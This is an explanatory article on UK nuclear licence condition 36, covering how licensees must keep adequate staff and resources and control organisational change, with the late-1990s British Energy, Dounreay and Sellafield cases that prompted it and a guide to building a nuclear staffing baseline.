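# Organisational capability and control of organisational change at nuclear licensees

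## What does a UK nuclear site licence require of the organisation that holds it?

Britain uses nuclear site licensing to decide which companies may build and run reactors, fuel plants and certain other nuclear facilities, and on what terms. Most of the terms cover matters such as maintenance, radioactive waste and emergency plans, but licence condition 36 (LC 36), "Organisational capability", covers the company itself. It requires the licence holder to keep enough money and people to run the site safely, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. A company may therefore have to justify merging two engineering departments, or leaving a post in its reactor physics team empty, before it does so, much as it would before altering a cooling pump.

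Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site in Great Britain without a licence. Regulations under the Act extend the rule to plants that make nuclear fuel, store it after use or produce isotopes for medicine and industry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public corporation that took over as regulator in 2014, grants the licences, inspects the sites and recovers its costs from the companies it licenses. The map in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) shows 36 licensed sites. Nuclear Restoration Services, which is dismantling Britain's older reactors, holds the licences for fourteen of them, and EDF Energy, which runs the later power stations, holds the licences for six. The others include Sellafield, the weapons factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield, submarine yards and a GE Healthcare plant at Amersham.

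Only a named company or other corporate body can hold a licence, which covers a defined site and a listed set of installations. The licensee has primary legal responsibility for safety on that site. The licence can last from the start of construction to the end of clean-up, which may be a century or more, but the licensee cannot transfer it. Another company that wants to take over the site must get its own licence and satisfy ONR that it is fit to hold one.

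The 1965 Act requires ONR to attach whatever conditions it thinks necessary or desirable for safety. In practice it attaches a standard set of 36 conditions, which are nearly identical across the 36 sites. Breach of a condition is a criminal offence, and ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), the previous edition of the guide, states that not only the licensee but also any person with duties on the site who committed the breach can be guilty.

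Most of the conditions set a goal and leave the method open. They repeatedly require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for subjects such as training, emergencies or changes to plant. One reason is that licensed sites vary so much. A rule that fixed the number of engineers at a twin-reactor station would not suit an isotope factory, but both can be required to write suitable arrangements. The wording also keeps responsibility with the company that operates the site, and it lets an inspector find fault either with a poor procedure or with a failure to follow a good one.

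LC 1, the interpretation clause, defines "safety", "modification" and many other terms, but not "adequate". Its meaning comes from guides that ONR writes for its own inspectors and, for LC 36, also from an industry guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). Under ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), inspectors are to treat arrangements consistent with the industry guide as sufficient for compliance. Licensees have therefore had a large part in deciding what counts as adequate, although ONR sits on the working group that maintains the guide. The Forum warns that paperwork added to satisfy a condition, outside the normal running of the business, breeds a culture concerned with appearing to comply while hidden weaknesses accumulate.

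Under LC 14, a licensee must have arrangements for producing documents that justify the safety of an installation at every phase of its life, from design to decommissioning. LC 1 defines these documents as the safety case. Under LC 23, the safety case for an operation must also identify the conditions and limits within which the operation is safe. These become "operating rules", which the licensee must keep to at all times. The safety case must show that the licensee has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, stopping only where the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

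The licensee writes and owns the safety case, which ONR assesses. Safety cases have grown long and complicated, as a government taskforce said in 2025. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that a single shorter guide would replace two, a change intended to make safety cases working documents that operators use again. The government also plans a larger reform, a Commission for Nuclear Regulation that would be fully functioning by summer 2028, but 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) finds it unclear how many of ONR's licensing functions the commission will take over.

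### The six paragraphs of licence condition 36

LC 36 dates from 1999, decades after the first licences. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) and ONR's *LC 36*, the inspection guide reissued in April 2026, both give its present wording. The guide is the best statement of how the regulator now interprets the condition.

Paragraph 1 requires the licensee to have, and keep, "adequate financial and human resources" for operating the site safely. A company can break this rule without reorganising, for example if retirements shrink a team until it can no longer do its work. The duty also continues long after the site stops producing electricity, because LC 1 defines "operations" to include maintenance, testing and the storage of radioactive waste.

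ONR wants its inspectors to check that the people named on the organisation chart have the ability and the time to do their jobs to the required standard. The energy department checks a company's financial standing before ONR grants a licence, but routine inspections do not normally cover finance afterwards. Inspectors instead watch for signs of a shortage of money, such as unfunded safety improvements, persistent staff shortages, late maintenance, or long periods in which someone not yet qualified fills a role. The inspector must first ask whether something else explains these signs, such as a technical difficulty or a national shortage of the skill. This approach seems likely to reveal a shortage of money only after it has begun to cause harm.

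Paragraph 2 requires adequate arrangements governing "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". It applies "without prejudice to the requirements of paragraph 1", so a licensee can follow its change procedure exactly and still be in breach if it ends up with too few people. Because the requirement covers changes that "may" affect safety, ONR expects licensees to assume that every post and every change could affect the management of safety until somebody demonstrates otherwise. This includes departments that do no work on the plant, such as human resources, finance and procurement. The arrangements must also catch changes that look harmless individually. ONR is wary of two reorganisations that each rely on the same spare engineer, and of "salami slicing", in which a company splits a large change into small ones that each attract less scrutiny.

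Paragraphs 3 and 4 appear in much the same words in most of the other conditions. ONR may require the licensee to submit any part of its arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved that part, the licensee may not amend it without fresh approval; ONR's word for this is "freeze". The approval covers the licensee's procedure for handling reorganisations. These two paragraphs do not deal with approval of a particular reorganisation.

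Under paragraph 5, the licensee's procedure must classify changes by their significance for safety and require documents that justify the safety of "any proposed change". The licensee must send these documents to ONR where appropriate. Even a minor change therefore needs a written justification, though ONR expects deeper analysis and challenge for more significant changes. Licensees commonly use numbered categories, and they involve ONR before making a change in the top category.

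Under paragraph 6, ONR can direct a licensee to halt a change to its structure or resources, and the licensee may not restart it without ONR's consent. This is a strong power over a commercial company, since it can stop a redundancy programme halfway through. However, the wording lets ONR halt only a change that is still under way. If the staff have already left, ONR would have to rely on paragraph 1 and argue that the remaining organisation is inadequate.

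### Competence, plant and organisation

Newcomers easily confuse LC 36 with two related licence conditions. Suppose a power station replaces a manually operated valve with an automatic one, and then proposes to run each shift with one fewer operator.

The new valve comes under LC 22, on modifications to existing plant, which covers whether it is as reliable as the old arrangement and what happens when it sticks. The remaining operators come under LC 12, which allows only suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEPs) to perform duties that may affect safety, so each of them needs the training and practice to look after the automatic system. The plan may satisfy both conditions and still be a bad one, because the operator who used to turn the valve may also have been the fifth member of a fire team that needs five. LC 36 covers whether the people left on the shift are enough, between them,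 for everything the shift may have to do.

LC 12 concerns whether a person is suited to a duty. It also covers "duly authorised persons", who control and supervise operations that may affect plant safety. If ONR notifies the licensee that it considers one of them unfit, that person must stop acting in that role. LC 22 concerns modifications, which LC 1 defines as alterations to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases. An organisation chart is none of these, so a company could redraw its own without triggering LC 22.

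LC 36 is clearly modelled on LC 22. In almost the same words, both require changes to be classified by safety significance and justified in documents, and both allow ONR to halt a change. LC 22 also provides for dividing a plant modification into stages, and if ONR so specifies, the licensee may not begin, or move from one stage to the next, without ONR's consent. LC 36 has no such provision, so on its wording alone ONR can stop a reorganisation but has no specific power to make a licensee wait for consent before starting one. Licensees' own arrangements can give ONR a say over the most serious changes, though ONR acknowledges that such powers have no formal legal basis and rest on agreement.

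When a safety engineer leaves and someone with the same experience takes the same job, normally only LC 12 applies. The LC 36 change procedure also applies when several such replacements happen in one area, or when the newcomer takes on different responsibilities. The 2026 inspection guide is slightly more cautious than its 2024 companion, because ONR now describes the change procedure as a complementary check on individual replacements, in case one has wider consequences than it seems to.

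ONR lists eight "building block" conditions that a company applying for its first licence must deal with at the outset, though it can leave many of its compliance arrangements until later. The eight include LC 12, LC 14 and LC 36. They leave out LC 22, which is reasonable because an applicant has no existing plant to modify. The applicant's organisation, however, is usually growing fast. ONR may ask the applicant to spend a period "shadow working", running itself as though it already held the licence, so that inspectors can see whether the arrangements work in practice.

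### Headquarters, the board and the meaning of "safety"

LC 36 applies to the whole licensee, not just its staff on the licensed site. A reorganisation at a distant head office or technical centre falls under the same arrangements as one in the control room, and ONR tells its inspectors to include these off-site changes in the sample they examine. Tenants who occupy part of a licensed site should have their own arrangements. The condition also applies to the board. If the only director with long experience of running reactors retires, the board loses knowledge that bears on safety, and the licensee should assess that loss as it would any other. The Safety Directors Forum places accountability for having enough people with the board.

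Parent companies are harder to regulate because the duty falls on the licensee, which is often a subsidiary. ONR therefore insists that the subsidiary be the "controlling mind" on its site. According to ONR's 2021 guide, the licensee must be free to shut the plant down without asking its owner, and the owner should not take technical staff the licensee needs unless the two have agreed on alternatives. If the owner decides on a cut that will weaken the licensee, the licensee must put the consequences through its own change procedure.

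Although LC 36 is broad in whom it covers, ONR reads it as applying only to nuclear safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and the protection of workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation risks. This is narrower than the LC 1 definition of "safety" as the safety of persons on or off the site, which would include a fall from scaffolding. Licensees may use the same procedure for security, environmental protection and ordinary workplace safety, where other rules apply, and some do. A January 2024 draft of the Safety Directors Forum's industry guide widened the whole scheme to cover all of these, but the working group had reversed the change by September. One drawback of a wider scheme listed in the published version is that it could draw attention away from the key nuclear posts.

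The Safety Directors Forum best explains the purpose of LC 36 in the same guide, where it proposes that licensees should have a "safety case for the organisation", equivalent to the safety cases they write for their plant. Its main component is the nuclear baseline, the licensee's justified record of the posts, numbers and skills that nuclear safety requires. On this view, a change to the organisation should receive the same care as a change to safety-related plant, starting when options are first considered. ONR similarly expects scrutiny "analogous" to that under LC 22.

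The phrase comes from the industry and has no standing in the licence. LC 14 requires safety cases for installations, and the word "baseline" does not appear in LC 36. The analogy is also loose. A plant's safety case ends in operating rules, such as a temperature that the operators must not exceed, and anyone can check a reading against the rule. An organisation has few such limits, one being the number of people who must be on shift. Most other questions, such as whether a company has enough metallurgists or a strong enough safety department, are matters of judgement, and a licensee can defend its judgement only if it has first written down which people it needs and why.

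## Why was a condition on organisational change added in 1999?

Until the 1990s most of Britain's nuclear licensees were state bodies with secure funding and large technical staffs, and none of their licence conditions dealt specifically with reorganisation. In 1996 the government sold the eight newer nuclear power stations to private investors as a new company, British Energy. Its two subsidiaries, Nuclear Electric in England and Scottish Nuclear in Scotland, ran the stations and held the licences for their own sites. Both had been losing staff before the sale, partly because the restructuring moved some into other companies. Soon after the sale, each began a systematic programme of job cuts, called "Vision 2000" in England and "Route 21" in Scotland. By January 2000 British Energy had cut just over 1,000 jobs since privatisation, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record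 of Parliament.

Privatisation alone cannot explain the new condition, because the state-owned companies were cutting staff too. They included the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which ran the former research site at Dounreay in the north of Scotland, and British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran Sellafield. Laurence Williams was then the chief inspector of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that did ONR's job before ONR existed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he told a committee of MPs that pressure to outsource and reduce staff had affected all the nuclear companies, and that he saw no significant difference between public and private ones. The only differences he had seen so far were that British Energy questioned the inspectors more and talked about how the City would react.

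Dounreay is an example of how organisational change could weaken a site run by a public body. In May 1998 a digger cut through a power cable, and the area that handled nuclear fuel lost its electricity for 16 hours, according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. The accident prompted the NII and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) to begin an audit of safety management on 1 June. Its terms of reference, given in Hansard (1998), started with "the effects of contractorisation", the replacement of employees by contractors. In September the two regulators reported that the site had more contract staff, fewer experienced workers and blurred responsibilities for safety, and that these changes had weakened it, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Williams called the UKAEA "over-dependent" on contractors for key functions, though The Independent also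 quoted his view that Dounreay was "currently safe". These findings do not prove that staff cuts caused the accident.

The regulators made 143 recommendations. The UKAEA accepted that it needed a "culture change" and published an action plan that November. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 89 of the recommendations had been discharged by the time the regulators issued their final report on the audit, and that some of the others concerned waste and decommissioning problems that would take decades to resolve.

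In August 1998, between the Dounreay visit and the report on it, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) prepared Britain's first report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety. *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance* (1998) acknowledged that badly planned staff cuts could harm safety, but assured other governments that the regulator had "sufficient powers under the licence to regulate such changes". Less than a year later, HSE added a condition on organisational change to every licence.

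### The audit of British Energy

The NII had inspected British Energy's job cuts in 1997 and early 1998. It found the company's written procedures for releasing staff generally acceptable, provided that managers applied them rigorously, but it had doubts about using them on teams that were already depleted. It planned to return in late 1998, but before it could, British Energy proposed merging its two licensees. The company would merge their technical teams on 1 January 1999 and apply for a single licence later.

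Late in the discussions the company disclosed that commercial obstacles might delay the single licence for years, but it still wanted to merge the technical teams on the planned date. The NII agreed to a joint board and to merging some functions with no bearing on safety, but would not agree to the rest until it had audited both licensees. It was also concerned because some recent safety reviews had been poor, promised improvements to plant were late, and the quality of some technical advice had slipped. Inspectors had pursued these problems one at a time and now suspected a common cause.

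The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American anti-nuclear group, attached the full audit report to its *Petition to Intervene in License Transfer Proceeding for the Oyster Creek* (2000), because British Energy half-owned a company that was buying American reactors. The auditors wanted to find out whether the cuts had reduced the licensees' capability, and to establish a baseline for judging later changes. They concentrated on the results of the cuts rather than the procedure for making them, which had been the focus of the inspections in 1997 and 1998. A core team of about eleven nuclear inspectors visited the English licensee's headquarters and technical centre near Gloucester in March 1999, the Scottish licensee's at East Kilbride in April, and some of the main contractors in May. They held confidential interviews with over 250 people, including everybody at some levels of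 the two companies, and checked the answers against documents.

Vision 2000 rested on a forecast that the English licensee would have less work, for example because it would make fewer modifications to its plant. The auditors summed up the idea as "doing less, with less". The work did not fall as expected, but the staff left anyway. The company filled the gaps with contractors, some of them former employees who had just taken voluntary severance, and the remaining staff had to supervise them as well as do their own jobs. The Scottish licensee had kept people in post until the planned work had fallen, as its procedure required. Some of its staff were still overloaded, because it had badly underestimated the amount of unplanned work.

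The auditors had expected the English licensee to have defined which skills it had to keep. It had not, so the cuts were "taking place without knowing the overall limit". In several nuclear specialisms the company had only one person left, a "singleton expert", and it struggled to replace those who resigned. For example, it was down to one specialist in graphite, which the cores of the advanced gas-cooled reactors are made of, before managers began spreading the knowledge to others. The auditors also told the company to recover its own expertise in radiation chemistry.

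The Scottish licensee was ahead in one respect, since it kept a register of posts and of the people qualified to fill them. But in some technical areas the register listed only contractors, and in at least one it listed nobody. Sections differed in how they decided whom to list, and the company had no procedure for removing people who had stopped practising the skill. Its formal aim was to have two people for each post, at least one of them an employee, which the auditors regarded as a minimum.

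Both companies' records showed some staff working a lot of overtime, and the interviews revealed more that nobody had recorded. Long hours can tire staff, and a company that does not know how many hours its current work takes also has little basis for deciding how many people it can do without.

The findings about the change procedure are the most troubling, because the NII had looked at this procedure a year earlier and thought it adequate. Managers were supposed to meet certain preconditions, called "enablers", before anyone left, such as a real reduction in work or a trained successor. In both companies they had relaxed some of these into open-ended commitments. For example, "provide a trained replacement before release" became "provide training", with no deadline. The auditors also found that managers had signed off releases after the person had gone, without having met all the enablers,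 and that some commitments were still unsigned long after the departure. They questioned the procedure itself too, because it could leave only one person with a scarce skill even if managers followed it faithfully.

Neither licensee had a policy on when to use contractors, and only one manager in the English company had written anything about being an "intelligent customer". The auditors concluded that staffing in some key safety areas was only just enough for the work and the licensee's duties, and that in a few areas it was too low.

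These are expert judgements, drawn mostly from interviews at head offices, and the sample of release records was small. The auditors did not measure any change in the risk of an accident. They apparently did not know whether lost corporate memory had contributed to incidents at the Scottish licensee's stations during the cuts, because they recommended that the licensee review those incidents to find out. The case for acting was that experience elsewhere had suggested such damage takes a while to show, and that specialists take years to replace.

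They also found a good deal to praise:

- Both licensees had kept safety divisions that were independent of the engineers who wrote the safety cases.
- Staff described commercially attractive work that had waited while safety projects were finished, and the auditors found no sign of anyone suppressing a safety concern.
- Managers who argued against cuts in their own areas had sometimes won smaller ones.
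- Some groups thought that downsizing had made them more efficient and had clarified who was responsible for what during reactor shutdowns.

The NII nevertheless told each licensee to stop its planned staff cuts until it could show that its forecasts of work were reliable and that its change procedure would not harm safety. Some teams had to grow, including the English licensee's own staff who assessed the strength of reactor structures. The report contains 103 recommendations, of which 65 are for the English licensee, 34 are for the Scottish one, two concern the merger and two require action plans within four weeks. The NII did not ask for any reactor to be shut down. It judged the problems significant over the medium to long term but "not such that they challenge the immediate safety" of the stations. It still withheld agreement to the merger, because specialists employed by one licensee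 would be advising the other's power stations. It thought the simplest solution was the single licence that British Energy had put off.

The *Sunday Times* obtained a draft of the report before its official release and warned that Sizewell B might no longer have anyone qualified to deal with a severe accident. British Energy dismissed this as "nonsense". The company told Nuclear Engineering International that the draft concerned technical support staff and not the numbers at particular stations, which is a fair description of the auditors' focus. Mike Low, who ran the English licensee, complained that the draft ignored measures already in place and predicted that the final version would be "far more balanced". The NII replied that the stations were operating within acceptable safety cases, but that it had to anticipate declining standards and could not "afford to wait until it is too late".

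The final report, published in January 2000, included good practices but still told the company to stop making cuts. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which was campaigning against a British Energy purchase at the time, had obtained both the draft and the final version. It wrote that the final report confirmed the draft's conclusions but left out much of the detailed reasoning, and it preferred the harsher draft. The two licensees accepted the main findings and set up teams to work through the recommendations with the regulator.

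### The thirty-sixth condition

HSE attached LC 36 to all nuclear site licences at the end of July 1999, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Obligations* (2001), although Williams dated it to August in his evidence to MPs. On either date, the condition came after the auditors' last visits and before they published their report. They noted this in a footnote, having assessed British Energy under a licence with 35 conditions.

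HSE's 2001 report gives the official reasons for adding the condition. Licensees had had arrangements for controlling organisational change since around the time of privatisation. HSE regulated these through voluntary agreements and two licence conditions written for other purposes, LC 17 (quality assurance) and LC 22 (modifications to plant). It then noticed "signs of increasing resistance to regulatory involvement" where such involvement might delay a licensee's commercial objectives. Reorganisations were also becoming larger and more frequent. In 1999 HSE concluded that the existing conditions were not enough.

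This seems to conflict with Williams telling MPs a few months later that he had met no significant challenge. The two statements can both be true if companies complained but still complied, as British Energy appears to have done over its merger. The NII withheld its agreement, and the company held back the safety-related part of the merger, though no condition expressly obliged it to wait. A regulator that depends on such restraint might well want a legal power before a company refuses to wait. HSE does not cite the audit as a reason for the condition, and there is too little evidence to say that one caused the other, but both came out of the same dispute.

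The original LC 36 was titled "Control of organisational change" and had five paragraphs, which closely match the last five of today's six. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) delayed the first four until April 2000 so that licensees could prepare, so at first only the power to halt change was in force. In the 2001 text, that power covered "all change" to the organisation's structure or resources. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, dated May 2009, has the narrower wording "the change".

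NII specialists spent the six months before April 2000 meeting licensees, advising them and negotiating over their arrangements. Every licensee submitted its arrangements on time, and HSE approved them. HSE also asked each licensee for a baseline and did not let it assume that its existing organisation was adequate. After British Energy, HSE had little choice, because a licensee that started from its 1999 staffing would have measured future cuts from a level that was already too low in places. Complete baselines took longer, so HSE accepted preliminary versions and allowed about a year to strengthen them.

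The Health and Safety Executive still refused, as it had in 1998, to set a minimum number of staff, because the right number depended on the skills retained, the needs of the site and how well the licensee controlled the expertise it bought in.

### Falsified data at Sellafield

In September 1999, weeks after LC 36 was introduced, BNFL told the NII that somebody had falsified quality records at a Sellafield plant making mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium. Workers were supposed to measure the diameter of sample fuel pellets, but some admitted copying earlier figures instead, according to a resolution text of the European Parliament (2000). The fuel was safe to use. An automatic system had already measured every pellet, and the falsified figures came from a second, manual check, as a minister explained in Hansard (2000).

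The NII blamed "a systematic management failure" in its report on the affair, one of three reports on Sellafield that HSE published on 18 February 2000. The investigators could not establish a motive, but according to Nuclear Engineering International they identified a badly designed workplace, a tedious job and an easily manipulated computer system as contributory factors.

Another of the three reports followed a rise in incidents at Sellafield in the first half of 1999. The NII had traced some of these to poor control and supervision and sent in a team that September, as the Health and Safety Executive's *HSE publishes Sellafield 'One Year On' report* describes. The team found that the site lacked a high-quality safety management system and the resources to carry out the one it had, according to *Health and Safety Executive team inspection of the control and supervision* (2000), a summary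 by Greenpeace, which wanted reprocessing to end. The third report covered the storage of liquid high-level waste.

| Report | Recommendations | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Dounreay, 1998 | 143 | 89 discharged by the final report |
| British Energy, January 2000 | 103 | Action plans due within four weeks |
| Sellafield, control and supervision, February 2000 | 28 | All later closed out |
| Sellafield, MOX data, February 2000 | 15 | NII accepted BNFL's responses to all by December 2000 |

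The three Sellafield reports made 65 recommendations, and BNFL had met 40 of them a year later, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield safety improving says report*. By subtraction, 22 of the 65 were in the report on liquid waste. To address the 28 on control and supervision, BNFL drew up a three-year plan, created a single safety management system and appointed one director with full accountability for the site, as Nuclear Engineering International's *NII satisfied with Sellafield* reported.

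Williams connected all this with BNFL's reorganisation. In the mid-1990s the company had divided Sellafield among several businesses while cutting and outsourcing staff, and the NII had written to it about both. According to edie, Williams told MPs on 7 March 2000 that the cuts and an over-complicated management structure had created the atmosphere in which the falsification took place. This explanation is persuasive for the problems with control and supervision, because the inspectors had found too few resources on the site, but it is weaker for the MOX plant. Bored workers can falsify data even in a fully staffed workshop if the computer system accepts copied numbers, and Williams himself mainly blamed people for not doing their jobs and managers for allowing it.

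### The later duty to keep adequate resources

In May 2009, LC 36 still had five paragraphs and its old title, and none of the paragraphs covered having enough money or people. The present first paragraph, on adequate resources, was in place by 2017, when it appeared in ONR's handbook under the condition's new title.

The most likely reason for the amendment is European law. In June 2009 the European Union adopted its first directive on the safety of nuclear installations, Directive 2009/71/Euratom. It required member states to make licence holders provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources for nuclear safety, and to put this into national law by July 2011. The new paragraph uses nearly the same words, and the link is inferred from this wording and the dates. A later directive revised the 2009 one, but the requirement for adequate resources was already in the original. The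 UK implemented the revision in August 2017, as ONR's *UK implementation of European Union Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2017) announced.

Whatever its origin, the amendment filled a gap the British Energy audit had exposed. Some of the teams the auditors met were already too small, and the 1999 condition contained no duty to replace the people who had left. It also contained no financial duty when British Energy ran out of money in 2002.

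## What is a nuclear baseline, and how is one drawn up?

A nuclear baseline is a licensee's justified list of the posts, numbers of people and skills that nuclear safety requires. It is the main record against which ONR judges the licensee's organisation. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), a guide for inspectors, gives the baseline two purposes. The main one is to demonstrate that the licensee has enough competent people, suitably organised, to remain in control of nuclear safety. The other is to provide a reference point, so that the licensee can see what a proposed change, such as removing a post or merging two teams, would alter.

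A site with plenty of capable people may satisfy the first purpose but fail the second if nobody has written down the reasoning behind its baseline. According to ONR's *Sellafield* (2025), the department that provides most of that site's emergency response had enough people in July 2025 to deal with any accident in the emergency plan, but it had not documented the rationale for its baseline. Without a written rationale, a manager who wants a smaller fire crew cannot tell why the crew is its present size. The inspector gave an amber rating (meaning ONR will seek improvement), partly because the omission raised the risk of losing capability in a reorganisation.

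A baseline can be a document, a database or a guide to records the company already keeps for other reasons, but ONR wants personnel and planning systems to mark baseline roles clearly so that a proposal to change one gets noticed. The Safety Directors Forum divides the work of producing a baseline into nine steps, starting with deciding who is responsible for it. A qualified person runs the process, line managers are responsible for the accuracy of their entries, and a senior executive is accountable for the conclusion that the organisation is adequate.

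### From activities to posts

The licensee next lists everything it does, on or off the site, that could affect nuclear safety. This includes writing safety cases, supervising contractors, responding to emergencies and governing the company, as well as running and maintaining plant.

From these activities the licensee derives roles. A role is a particular responsibility, such as approving changes to a safety case, whereas a post is a position on the organisation chart. A role belongs in the baseline if somebody could harm nuclear safety by doing it badly or not doing it at all, and the harm may be slow or roundabout. Some licensees sort roles by the kind of effect they can have, as the Safety Directors Forum describes:

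- **Immediate and direct.** A control room operator who opens the wrong valve alters the state of the plant at once.
- **Latent and direct.** A designer who specifies the wrong steel for a pipe also affects the plant, but the pipe may not fail for years.
- **Latent and indirect.** A personnel director never touches the pipe, but a poor pay policy can drive away the inspectors who would have found the crack.

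The terms are not entirely settled. ONR at one point explains "latent" as "direct but not immediate", but its formal definition of the baseline also covers indirect effects. ONR also wants the baseline to include roles that make a positive contribution, such as the independent reviewer who catches other people's mistakes.

ONR expects the licensee to extend the baseline down to the level where work no longer affects nuclear safety, and rejects a managerial grade as the cut-off. The older practice of listing only senior people falls short because it can leave out control room staff, fitters and safety case authors, whose work affects safety even though they may manage nobody. If the baseline named only the supervisor of a maintenance team, the company could halve the team without changing the baseline.

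The baseline should not include every post with some link to nuclear safety, because scrutinising them all fully would take effort away from the more important ones. The Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a canteen, which feeds people who do safety work but whose link to safety may be too tenuous to record. The Forum would also leave out most finance, procurement and administrative posts, unless the holder has a specific nuclear safety duty or helps to meet a licence condition.

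A post can be outside the nuclear baseline and still come under the change procedure, so leaving posts out of the baseline is consistent with ONR's view that licensees should assume any department could affect safety. If a maintenance department loses its clerk, for example, the engineers may have to order their own spare parts and will have less time for engineering. ONR expects licensees to consult the baseline when changes to posts outside it affect posts within it in this way.

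The licensee then assigns the roles to posts. One person often holds several roles, which is acceptable if the roles do not conflict and the person has time for all of them. ONR's example of a conflict is a person who performs an operational role and also oversees the same activity. An engineer who runs the maintenance of the cooling pumps, for instance, should not also audit it. Emergency roles need particular care, because an accident can require a person to perform at once several roles that they normally perform at different times. Contractors who work as part of the licensee's own organisation can also hold baseline posts, and the record should identify them.

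### How many people are enough?

Licensees have differed over how much work the baseline should cover. Some have included only the work needed to remain safe and comply with the law, while others have included normal operations or even an accelerated programme. The Safety Directors Forum now recommends that the baseline describe a "fully capable organisation", one that can sustain nuclear safety through normal operations and reasonably foreseeable events. This requires more people than the minimum staffing level, which ONR defines as the qualified workers who must be present at all times for safe operation and emergency response.

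A few operators may be able to shut down a reactor and keep it cool overnight, but they cannot also inspect its welds, revise its safety case and train their successors. A baseline set at this overnight minimum would also be useless for judging cuts, because a company could dismiss most of its engineers and still be above it. ONR allows a baseline for merely keeping a plant shut down only where that is the licensee's purpose.

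A licensee may start its baseline from current staff numbers, but it must explain how it knows they are adequate. For an established site, ONR accepts evidence that the plant has operated well and safely at the stated staffing level. The Safety Directors Forum suggests looking at workload, overtime and maintenance backlogs from the same period. Neither body expects a detailed analysis of every task, which ONR considers impracticable.

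That is a reasonable concession, but a good record is weak evidence about roles whose effects are not immediately visible. In 1999, British Energy's stations were operating within acceptable safety cases even though some of the teams supporting them were already too small. ONR therefore also asks for indicators that can give warning before performance falls.

A new site has no record of its own, so it can either use figures from similar plants, adjusted for differences in how they work and are regulated, or calculate from first principles. The calculation uses a utilisation factor, the share of working time for which a person is available after leave, training, sickness and similar absences. A company generally chooses one factor for the whole business.

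For example, a hypothetical team that assesses ageing pipework has 1,050 person-days of work a year. A year has about 260 weekdays. With a utilisation factor of 0.7, each person supplies 260 × 0.7 = 182 days, and 1,050 ÷ 182 is 5.8, so the team needs six posts. If everybody on the team spends 20% of their available time on duties unrelated to nuclear safety, such as checking fire doors in the offices, ONR expects the licensee to subtract that time. Each person then supplies 182 × 0.8 = 145.6 days, and 1,050 ÷ 145.6 is 7.2, so the team needs eight posts.

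| | No other duties | 20% of time on other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Days supplied per person | 182 | 145.6 |
| Posts needed | 6 | 8 |
| Days supplied with every post filled | 1,092 | 1,165 |
| Days supplied with one vacancy | 910 | 1,019 |
| Shortfall against 1,050 days with one vacancy | 140 | 31 |

The result depends heavily on an assumption the company makes itself. If it chose a factor of 0.8, the team with other duties would need seven posts instead of eight, but staff would still be ill or on courses just as often. ONR therefore expects the licensee to keep checking that staffing is sufficient after introducing a new structure, whatever factor it used in the design.

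The factor allows only for short absences. When somebody will be away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal risk assessment of what happens to that person's safety duties. If the post will be left empty during a long secondment or illness, the Safety Directors Forum recommends putting the absence through the change procedure, much as a company would a reorganisation. With one person away for six months, the team of six would lose about 91 days' work, and the full team has only 42 days to spare.

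### Gaps and vulnerabilities

The licensee then compares the number of people it needs with the number in post. In the invented team of six, one vacancy leaves 13% of the work undone. In the team of eight, the same vacancy leaves only 3% undone, mainly because rounding 7.2 up to eight gave it a margin, and the team could probably cope for a while by postponing something unimportant. ONR does not treat every gap as a breach. It expects the licensee to know where its gaps are, have measures for covering them and have a credible plan for filling them, for instance by recruiting, moving staff or delaying work.

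A singleton expert creates a different kind of problem. Suppose that 60 of the 1,050 days of work are for a fracture calculation that only one of the eight engineers can do. If that engineer resigns, the other seven have 1,019 days available for the remaining 990 days of work, but none of them can do the calculation. Hiring another general engineer would fill the vacancy but not replace the lost expertise. Even if the expert never resigns, a utilisation factor of 0.7 implies that they are unavailable on 78 weekdays a year.

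Licensees use a vulnerability analysis to look for such weaknesses before they cause harm. Besides vacancies and singletons, the Safety Directors Forum wants them to look for people with too many roles, groups approaching retirement together, clusters of inexperienced staff, heavy dependence on contractors, and secondees who might all return to their employers at once. Its example analysis shows a small department with twelve people for nine posts, according to the sum of the rows, although the printed totals are different. The surplus is all in policy and strategy, which has four people for one post. The safety manager is about to retire, retirement is also pending among the senior engineers, another engineer is a singleton without an immediate successor, and the department has no plan for any of these problems.

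Sellafield had a comparable imbalance on a much larger scale. After an inspection in November, ONR (2023) reported that the site's spent fuel plants had about 370 posts of their own and relied on about 200 more in a separate engineering department. The site had filled around 90% of its plant engineer posts there but was about 42% short of reliability engineers, who deal with the longer-term ageing of the plant. An average over all 570 posts would have hidden this shortage. ONR gave an amber rating, partly because of the shortage and partly because of a badly controlled reorganisation in the engineering department.

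The remedy for a vulnerability depends on its cause. A manager can train a successor for one expert, but only the company's leaders can lift a recruitment ban or change a pay policy that is driving people away. The Safety Directors Forum therefore recommends analysing vulnerabilities at both the manager's level and the company's. Where a skill is scarce nationally, a licensee may employ or train more people than its workload requires. Some companies are jointly developing criticality specialists, who work to prevent accidental nuclear chain reactions. Companies share such schemes and can pool resources through the sub-group on scarce resources in the Safety Directors Forum's *Organisational Capability Working Group*.

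Some licensees grade each vulnerability red, amber or green and review the results every quarter. The Safety Directors Forum suggests that if the same vulnerability keeps appearing and nobody acts on it, either the baseline is wrong or the department has some other problem. A company short of money will be tempted to decide that the baseline is wrong, because it can then close the gap by deleting the post, but it should first have some evidence that the work no longer needs doing.

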